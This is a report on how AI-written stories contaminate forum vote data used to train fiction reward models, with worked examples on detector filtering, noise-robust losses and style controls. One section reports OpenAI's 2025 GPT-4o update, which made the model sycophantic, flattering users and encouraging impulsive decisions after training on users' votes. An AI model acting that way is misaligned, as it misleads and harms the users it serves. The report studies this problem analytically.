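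One cause is chance. A sample of 100 stories from the example generator has a 37% chance of including no twist stories, and a model trained on that sample can't learn to write them. A sample of 25,000 would almost certainly include some. But if a kind of story makes up only one in 50,000, even a sample of 25,000 has a 61% chance of missing it.

Model collapse tends to remove rare kinds of writing whether or not anyone likes them, while selection by readers can make a rare kind common. Both reduce variety in the long run.

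Collapse may be avoidable if developers keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. The models' errors grew from round to round when new text replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to everything collected so far. They also proved, for a much simpler kind of model, that errors stay below a fixed limit if the data accumulate.

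GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so the language experiment shows that a model can preserve what was in its starting data, but it doesn't show that the model preserves the variety of human fiction. Nobody selected the generated stories by quality either. Keeping old data would slow the effect of votes, as the human stories did in the example above, but it wouldn't stop readers' preferences from changing the mixture. If every round adds as many machine-written stories as there were human ones at the start, human stories make up a tenth of the collection after nine rounds.

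Later papers differ on how much machine-written text is safe. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because errors can stay below a limit and still be higher than they would be with purely human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on machine-written data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical to keeping models stable.

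Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant experiment for Reddit in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. They fine-tuned small models on Reddit posts, tweets and Wikipedia paragraphs for 20 rounds, adding both generated text and fresh human text each time. With one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the new text was machine-written. Both fell more at an eighth and a quarter, and the losses levelled off at about a half. Losses were clear with one collection of Reddit posts and small with another, so no single percentage is safe for every forum.

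Lower variety in machine-written fiction isn't by itself a sign of either process, because it can arise in a single training run, before anyone posts a story. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed one family of models through successive stages of training and found that training after the initial text-prediction stage narrowed the range of themes, emotions and styles in their fiction.

### Votes on chatbots' answers

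The best-documented case of users' votes changing a widely used model is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' votes sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the problem. The votes may not be the only cause, since OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it called this explanation an early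 assessment. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release help explain how the problem reached users. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update. A test based on users' immediate approval was poorly suited to catching a fault that users approved of. LitBench has a similar weakness, because it measures how well a reward model predicts votes, so it can't show whether readers are voting for the wrong things.

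*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a chatbot's reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of reactions. The paper still warns against using the model alone, because it mainly captures a positive tone. The reactions themselves recorded only a small part of what makes a reply good.

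Companies can also tune a model to win votes on a public leaderboard. LMArena shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same question and ranks the models by which answers people prefer. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had optimised for conversation, rather than the version it released to the public. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. A company can tune for the leaderboard without training on its votes, by trying several versions and entering the one people like best. The case is therefore better evidence that votes influence what companies build than that a model learned from votes directly.

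The loop should be slower on fiction forums than on these services. ChatGPT's users know they are rating a machine, every answer they rate comes from OpenAI's own models, and the company can use the ratings in its next update. On r/WritingPrompts, machine-written stories compete with human ones, and votes can take years to reach a published dataset. LitBench, for example, appeared in 2025 with training stories from before 2023. At that pace, ten rounds of selection would take decades.

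ChatGPT ratings and forum votes are also biased in different ways. A ChatGPT user rates an answer to their own question, so flattering them can earn a thumbs-up. Most forum voters didn't write the prompt, so they have less reason to reward flattery. But a story's score and position on the page influence their votes, and neither affects a private rating in ChatGPT.

### How strong the loop could be

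Human readers still supply real information, which is one reason to worry less. If they vote for better stories, training on their votes should produce stories they like more, even if a machine wrote every candidate. Ferbach and colleagues' theory supports this. But readers can choose only among the stories that people post, and the same theory predicts that variety will shrink as the average reward rises. In the example, comic stories were popular with everyone, but readers who prefer them eventually have almost none to read.

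Bans would stop the feedback completely only if moderators caught every machine-written story. Moderators tend to miss the subtler ones, so a ban is another form of selection. Suppose they leave up 30% of the stories written in an obvious machine style and 90% of those in a subtler one. The ratio of subtle to obvious stories then triples before anyone votes. In the selection formula, this is equivalent to a reward advantage of log 3, or about 1.1, which is larger than the advantage of twist stories over plain ones. A generator trained on the surviving stories would learn to write in the subtle style.

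The most convincing objection is that votes on fiction are probably a tiny part of any major model's training. LitBench's 43,827 training pairs equal about 0.3% of the 15 million pairs the Qwen team took from Stack Exchange, and that team left out Reddit's votes. OpenAI says it combines reward signals from many sources. A bias from r/WritingPrompts could easily disappear among so much other data.

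Kovač and colleagues' results weaken this objection somewhat. When they trained models on data from several sites at once, the text a model generated for one site depended mostly on the human data from that site. If the same is true of genres, a small collection of forum stories could noticeably affect a model's fiction but barely affect its code or answers to questions. They compared whole sites, though, so this is only a possibility.

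Reward models trained on forum votes may also be too poor at judging machine-written text to push a generator consistently in one direction, as the weak results of LitBench's reward model on such text suggest. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) found a similar problem in a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes, which scored machine-written answers based on relevant evidence below irrelevant answers taken from related questions. An unreliable reward model can still do harm, because training can exploit its mistakes.

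If machine-written stories are usually posted first, the timing rule can teach a reward model to penalise machine style. A generator trained with that reward model would write prose that is less recognisable as machine-written, and moderators would find its stories harder to catch.

No well-known study has traced the whole feedback loop for fiction. Researchers could run a small version by having readers vote on a mix of human-written and machine-written stories, training a generator on the votes, and repeating the process for several rounds with the generator's stories and new readers. Comparing this generator with a second one trained only on votes on human-written stories would show how much the machine-written stories in the vote data changed the results.

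## Ways to keep vote data usable

The surest way to keep machine-written stories out of a dataset is to use only stories from before ChatGPT's release. Researchers who want newer stories can try to remove the machine-written ones, correct for them in training, or pay readers to judge stories whose origin they know. Only paid ratings also avoid automated votes, which can affect older stories too because people could buy votes long before 2022.

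### Cutoff dates

Old text contains almost no machine writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 older web pages. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, but it was probably wrong about them, since Pangram's detector flagged none of those.

With a cutoff at November 2022, the dataset can't grow, and even its newest stories are now four years old. A reward model trained on it learns what the forum's readers liked then, and both the readers and their tastes may have changed. Language models have probably also been trained on the stories, which does little harm when the stories are used for training but can inflate scores when they are used for testing, a concern LitBench raises.

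A cutoff also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be neutral about machine style. The model learns how to score that style only from pairs of one human-written and one machine-written story, and a dataset of old stories has none. Training therefore doesn't correct any leaning the underlying language model already had. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tend to favour machine-written stories, so a model trained on clean data could still overrate them.

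### Filtering with a detector

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 stories from 2025, of which 1,000 are machine-written, and runs a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector removes 800 of the machine-written stories and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones. The machine-written share falls from 10% to 2.2%, or 200 of the remaining 9,110 stories.

With random pairing, filtering with a good detector cuts the share of pairs with at least one machine-written story from 19% to about 4%. In a dataset the size of LitBench's training set, that would still leave about 1,900 mixed pairs, enough to teach a reward model to favour or penalise machine style. But a story that gets past the detector probably shows fewer signs of that style, so the reward model would have less to recognise.

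In recent tests, the results depended heavily on the detector's version. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully machine-written documents and flagged no human-written ones. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested an earlier version on scientific abstracts shortly after the release of GPT-5.4. That version also flagged no human-written abstracts, but it classified 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully human-written. A May 2026 update did much better. The table applies these error rates to the 10,000 stories, although neither test used forum fiction.

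| Detector | Machine-written stories left | Human-written stories lost | Machine-written share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 200 | 90 | 2.2% |
| 96.7% sensitivity, no false positives | 33 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 34% sensitivity, no false positives | 660 | 0 | 6.8% |

The last row assumes that every machine-written story came from a model not yet included in the detector's training data. Real forums receive stories from many models, but researchers should still rerun the filter after each detector update, particularly on stories posted soon after a popular model's release.

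Some machine writing is hard to catch even with an up-to-date detector. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram's high scores for AI-written text largely disappeared after "humanization", which rewrites a text to hide signs of AI. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed AI-rewritten abstracts more often in some fields than in others. If its miss rate also varies by genre, a filter could remove most of a forum's AI-written horror stories but leave many of its AI-written comedies.

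Losing the 90 human stories matters mainly because false positives often share a style, so the lost stories may not be a random sample. Writing by non-native English speakers is one example, according to *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors.

Suppose 450 human-written stories share a formal style. Each is paired once with a story in another style, and they win half of these pairs. If the detector wrongly removes 60 of them, 45 of which had won, the remaining 390 win 46% of their pairs. A reward model trained on the filtered data would learn a small penalty for formal prose, about −0.15, even though readers were neutral about it. This could happen if a detector mostly flags polished stories, as Originality.ai's may have done with r/nosleep's top posts.

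Two researchers can also filter the same stories and end up with different datasets if they use different detectors. Bestvater and colleagues ran 62,370 web pages through Pangram's open and commercial detectors, which gave the same result for 96% of them. A difference on 4% of all pages is considerable when only about a tenth of pages contain AI writing.

### Author history, labels and removals

A researcher could keep only stories by people who were already posting before late 2022. On LessWrong, Pangram flagged far more posts by new users than by established ones, so this filter could remove much of the AI writing without examining any text.

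Keeping only stories by established writers would also remove every honest newcomer's work. Suppose established writers posted 4,000 of the 10,000 stories, and 3% of theirs are machine-written. The filter leaves 120 machine-written stories, fewer than the detector left in the first example, but it discards 5,120 human-written ones. The 120 come from long-standing members who took up AI and from old accounts that changed hands. The reward model would learn only from writers who had stayed on the forum for years, and they may write differently from beginners.

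Researchers can use labels and moderators' removals with almost no effort, by dropping labelled stories and checking some months later which others are still online. But labels depend on authors' honesty, and outsiders can't always tell whether a moderator or the author removed a missing story. The next table assumes that labels and removals together cover 300 of the 1,000 machine-written stories and no human-written ones.

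| Remedy | Stories kept | Machine-written stories among them | Human-written stories lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at November 2022 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Detector (80% sensitivity, 1% false positives) | 9,110 | 200 (2.2%) | 90 |
| Author history | 4,000 | 120 (3.0%) | 5,120 |
| Labels and removals | 9,700 | 700 (7.2%) | 0 |
| Author history, then detector | 3,865 | 24 (0.6%) | 5,159 |

Combining author history with a detector gives the cleanest recent data but also removes more than half the human-written stories. That may be acceptable for a test set, which needs only a few thousand stories. For training, the detector alone is usually the better choice.

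### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

A developer can also keep all the pairs and change the training loss so that wrong labels do less harm. Most recent work on this concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as reward models, so these corrections apply to reward models too.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a simple version, which assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong:

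corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example, a model gives story A a 69% chance of beating story B. The ordinary loss is 0.37 if the label is A and 1.17 if it is B. With ε at 10%, the corrected losses are 0.27 and 1.27. If readers really preferred A, the label is A 90% of the time, and the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 1.27 = 0.37. This equals the ordinary loss when the label is always correct.

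The errors cancel out only if they are equally likely in every pair, but contamination makes them more likely in some pairs than in others. In the earlier timing example, readers preferred the machine-written story 60% of the time, but it won only 27% of the kept pairs because it was usually posted first. Ordinary training turned this into a penalty of about −1 for machine style. With ε at 10%, the corrected loss is lowest when the model gives the machine-written story a 21% chance of winning, calculated as (0.27 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20). The penalty grows to about −1.3 because the correction treats some of the machine-written stories' wins as mistakes.

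In that example, the labels are all correct, since the chosen story got the higher score in every kept pair. The timing rule distorted the data by dropping pairs, and correcting labels can't restore them.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random and systematic errors using people's preferences between chatbot answers. In one test they reversed some labels at random, and in another they reversed labels according to length, which created a false preference for shorter answers. The table shows how often three methods then picked the better answer in the test set. Dr. DPO is a loss designed for noisy labels. GAPO, the researchers' own method, gives less weight to pairs whose ranking weakens most after a small change to the model.

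| Labels reversed | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 20%, by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 40%, by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr. DPO helped when label errors were random, but it did worse than both ordinary DPO and guessing when 20% or more of the labels were systematically wrong. When 10% were wrong this way, it beat ordinary DPO by about ten points, so such a loss function may be useful when few labels are wrong.

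A newer method has a similar weakness. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair its own weight, from 1, which keeps the label as given, to 0, which reverses it. A language model trained this way with 30% of labels reversed at random won 55% of comparisons against one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. But in a simulation where the errors depended on an irrelevant feature, the method barely corrected the direction of the learned preference. The angle between the learned and true directions was 0.57, compared with 0.59 for ordinary training and 0.15 for training on correct labels.

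Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any method can spot a wrong label from one annotation. If the true odds in a pair are 69 to 31, and right and wrong labels are equally likely beforehand, even the best test will be wrong 31% of the time. Close contests between stories will therefore always be hard to check from a single annotation.

Results are better when the developer knows what the errors depend on. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimated a separate error probability for each pair from features such as length. When 40% of labels were reversed according to such features, their method reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for the fixed-rate correction. For stories, the features could include each story's detector score. But the votes alone can't show whether readers dislike a style or errors only make it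 look that way, so a developer would need outside evidence.

Tests with random errors therefore don't show that a loss can handle contamination. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tested robustness by swapping 5% to 30% of labels at random. Systematic errors aren't always worse, though. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in ratings hardly affected a reward model, while random errors gradually made it worse. Such a shift leaves most comparisons unchanged, whereas contamination can favour or penalise one kind of story.

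### Controlling for machine style

Statisticians often separate two influences by adding one of them to the model as a control variable. Here the control could be a detector's score, D, which runs from 0 for human writing to 1 for machine writing:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + γ × (D(A) − D(B)))

Training estimates γ along with the reward model's parameters, and the developer then drops the γ term and scores stories with r alone. In the timing example, γ could come out at about −1 and account for the whole penalty, so that r neither raises nor lowers a story's score for machine style.

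Chatbot leaderboards already use this approach for length and formatting. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), it has been the default on Arena.ai's leaderboard since May 2025. A reliable estimate takes a lot of votes. In *RSI Arena*'s first round, 795 votes weren't enough to establish that longer answers had any advantage.

The result can be hard to interpret. In a much larger analysis, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers. Controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 chatbots at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that a control can remove real differences in quality, since a long answer may win because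 it is more complete. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted results side by side.

The same thing could happen with stories. If machine-written stories have better pacing and readers vote for it, γ will absorb part of that effect and the reward model will undervalue good pacing. The plot features that Russell and colleagues identified could also serve as controls, and they are harder for writers to edit away than wording. But readers may well care whether a story has subplots, so controlling for plot features would probably remove more real quality.

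A leaderboard gives each chatbot one fixed rating, but a reward model reads the text and can learn to recognise machine style itself. The style's effect can then end up in r instead of γ. The developer could estimate γ first with a simpler model and hold it fixed, though this would work only as well as that estimate.

One value of γ may not suit all readers either. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment with ordinary language models, the log-odds that trained writers would choose an excerpt were about 2.0 lower at the highest detector score than at the lowest. For general readers, the paper's figures imply that the log-odds were about 0.6 higher. A forum has both kinds of reader, in unknown proportions.

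Developers can't use posting time as a control after applying the timing rule, because the chosen story is then always the later one and posting order predicts every label. To control for time, they have to start with a set that includes the pairs the rule drops.

### Reporting flagged pairs separately

A correction can improve accuracy on some pairs and reduce it on others without changing the overall figure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested an existing length correction on a reward model. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, but accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style and fell from 88% to 60% on pairs where it had the fancier one.

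Contamination can also hide which model is better on human-written stories. Suppose 220 of a test set's 2,480 pairs contain one story flagged as AI-written. Model A is right on 79% of the other pairs and 60% of the flagged ones, while model B is right on 78% and 75%. Model B leads overall, by 77.7% to 77.3%, although model A is slightly better on the pairs that are probably all human-written.

Researchers can test whether a model favours machine style by dividing the flagged pairs according to which story won. If the model is right on 90% of the pairs that the flagged story won but only 40% of those it lost, it favours that style. This test requires only a detector and removes no data, but the groups may be small. With 220 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, and it grows as the pairs are divided further.

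### Fresh ratings

Paid ratings avoid most of these problems. Readers see both stories at once, in random order and without a score, so neither starts with an advantage. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected their 10,920 judgments this way. Pangram flagged none of the excerpts by the human writers, which is some evidence that the writers hadn't used a chatbot.

New human writing is expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues report a median cost of $81 to fine-tune a model and generate 100,000 words, about 0.3% of what their trained writers would charge for the same length. This implies that the writers would charge roughly $27,000, or 27 cents a word. At that rate, a 450-word story would cost about $120, and 500 of them about $60,000. Forum stories from before ChatGPT are a much cheaper source of human writing, and new ratings of them would at least reflect current tastes.

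Paying readers for new ratings is more practical for testing than for training. If a reader earns $15 an hour and takes five minutes to compare two short stories, each judgment costs $1.25. Ten judgments on each of 500 pairs would cost $6,250, but the same number on as many pairs as LitBench's training set would cost about $550,000. *Rewarding Creativity* uses a test set of 500 pairs judged by expert screenwriters, who gave reasons for each choice. A model's accuracy on a set that size would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

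Ten readers may not be enough when opinions are close. If 57% of all readers would prefer one story, a panel of 11 would favour it only 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 92% of the time. Popular forum stories have an advantage here because they can attract hundreds of votes.

Some researchers, including Xia and colleagues, save money by having language models do part of the ranking, but this adds the models' biases to the labels. Li and colleagues instead used 12,000 pairs with written human critiques to guide training on another 48,000 pairs that had only labels. If raters explain their choices, a small set of judgments can help with training on many other pairs.

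A small set of independent judgments can also help correct a large vote dataset. Three hundred judgments on mixed pairs would estimate the bonus readers give machine style to within about 0.23. The developer could compare this estimate with the bonus implied by the votes and use the difference to set γ.

### Whether authorship should matter

One objection to removing AI-written stories is that a reward model should give a high score to any story readers prefer, whoever or whatever wrote it. Developers also use these models mainly to judge machine-written stories, so training data that excludes such stories may not suit the task. In a test on new machine-written stories, though, people agreed with the reward model from Fein and colleagues more than half the time.

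A vote for an undisclosed machine-written story shows what a reader liked while assuming that a person wrote it. It doesn't establish which story the reader would choose knowing the truth, or which human writing readers value. Labels alone can change readers' choices, as Haverals and Martin's experiment showed. Anyone who uses forum stories as a sample of human storytelling, as D K and Hatzel did, also needs to know that people wrote them, however popular they are.

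One could argue that the effect of author labels is just prejudice. Haverals and Martin found that evaluators judged identical features in opposite ways depending on the supposed author, which is hard to justify as a judgment of the prose. But readers may have good reasons to care who wrote a story, such as wanting contact with another person, and votes cast without that information can't reflect those reasons.

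The first view is reasonable for a developer who only wants to please readers, provided the votes show what readers truly prefer. The timing rule alone can prevent that, so even a developer who doesn't care about authorship has to know which stories are machine-written to check for this kind of bias. Marking suspected stories is usually better than deleting them, because each user of the dataset can then decide whether to keep them.

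### What the documentation should state

The documentation first has to define "machine-written". *Frontier models need only one text* separates who wrote the prose from who supplied the ideas. Pangram classed human prose based on AI ideas as human 96% of the time, so a Pangram filter would keep most stories that a chatbot plotted and a person wrote.

The detector's version and threshold are also worth recording. In their study of self-published novels, Chakrabarty and colleagues name the version of Pangram they used and the share of flagged text that put a book in each category. Zilinskas and colleagues identify the exact release of their data and report how many votes each filtering step removed. The table shows what similar documentation might look like for the 10,000 stories.

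| Subject | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Stories from January to December 2025; text and scores downloaded on 1 July 2026 |
| Forum rules | Full AI ban all year; no stories that had disappeared by 1 July 2026 |
| Definition | "Machine-written" includes AI translations but not human prose based on an AI outline |
| Detector | Name, version, threshold and date of use; 890 of 10,000 stories flagged and kept |
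| Error rates | 20 false positives on 2,000 stories from the same forum in 2020 and 2021; 80% sensitivity on stories from current models |
| Pairs | Later story must have the higher score; 1,700 pairs with one flagged story, which won 600 |
| Votes | Scores as Reddit showed them; no check for automated votes |

These entries let other people check the data. The detector flagged 890 stories, or 8.9%. Because it catches 80% of machine-written stories and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the estimated machine-written share is (0.089 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 10%. Flagged stories won 35% of their pairs against unflagged ones, so a reward model trained on the data would probably learn a penalty of about 0.6 in log-odds for machine style.

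The dates and detector scores should be stored with each story as well as in the documentation. Li and colleagues combined LitBench's training pairs with five other collections, and someone who downloads a mixture like that may never see the original documentation.
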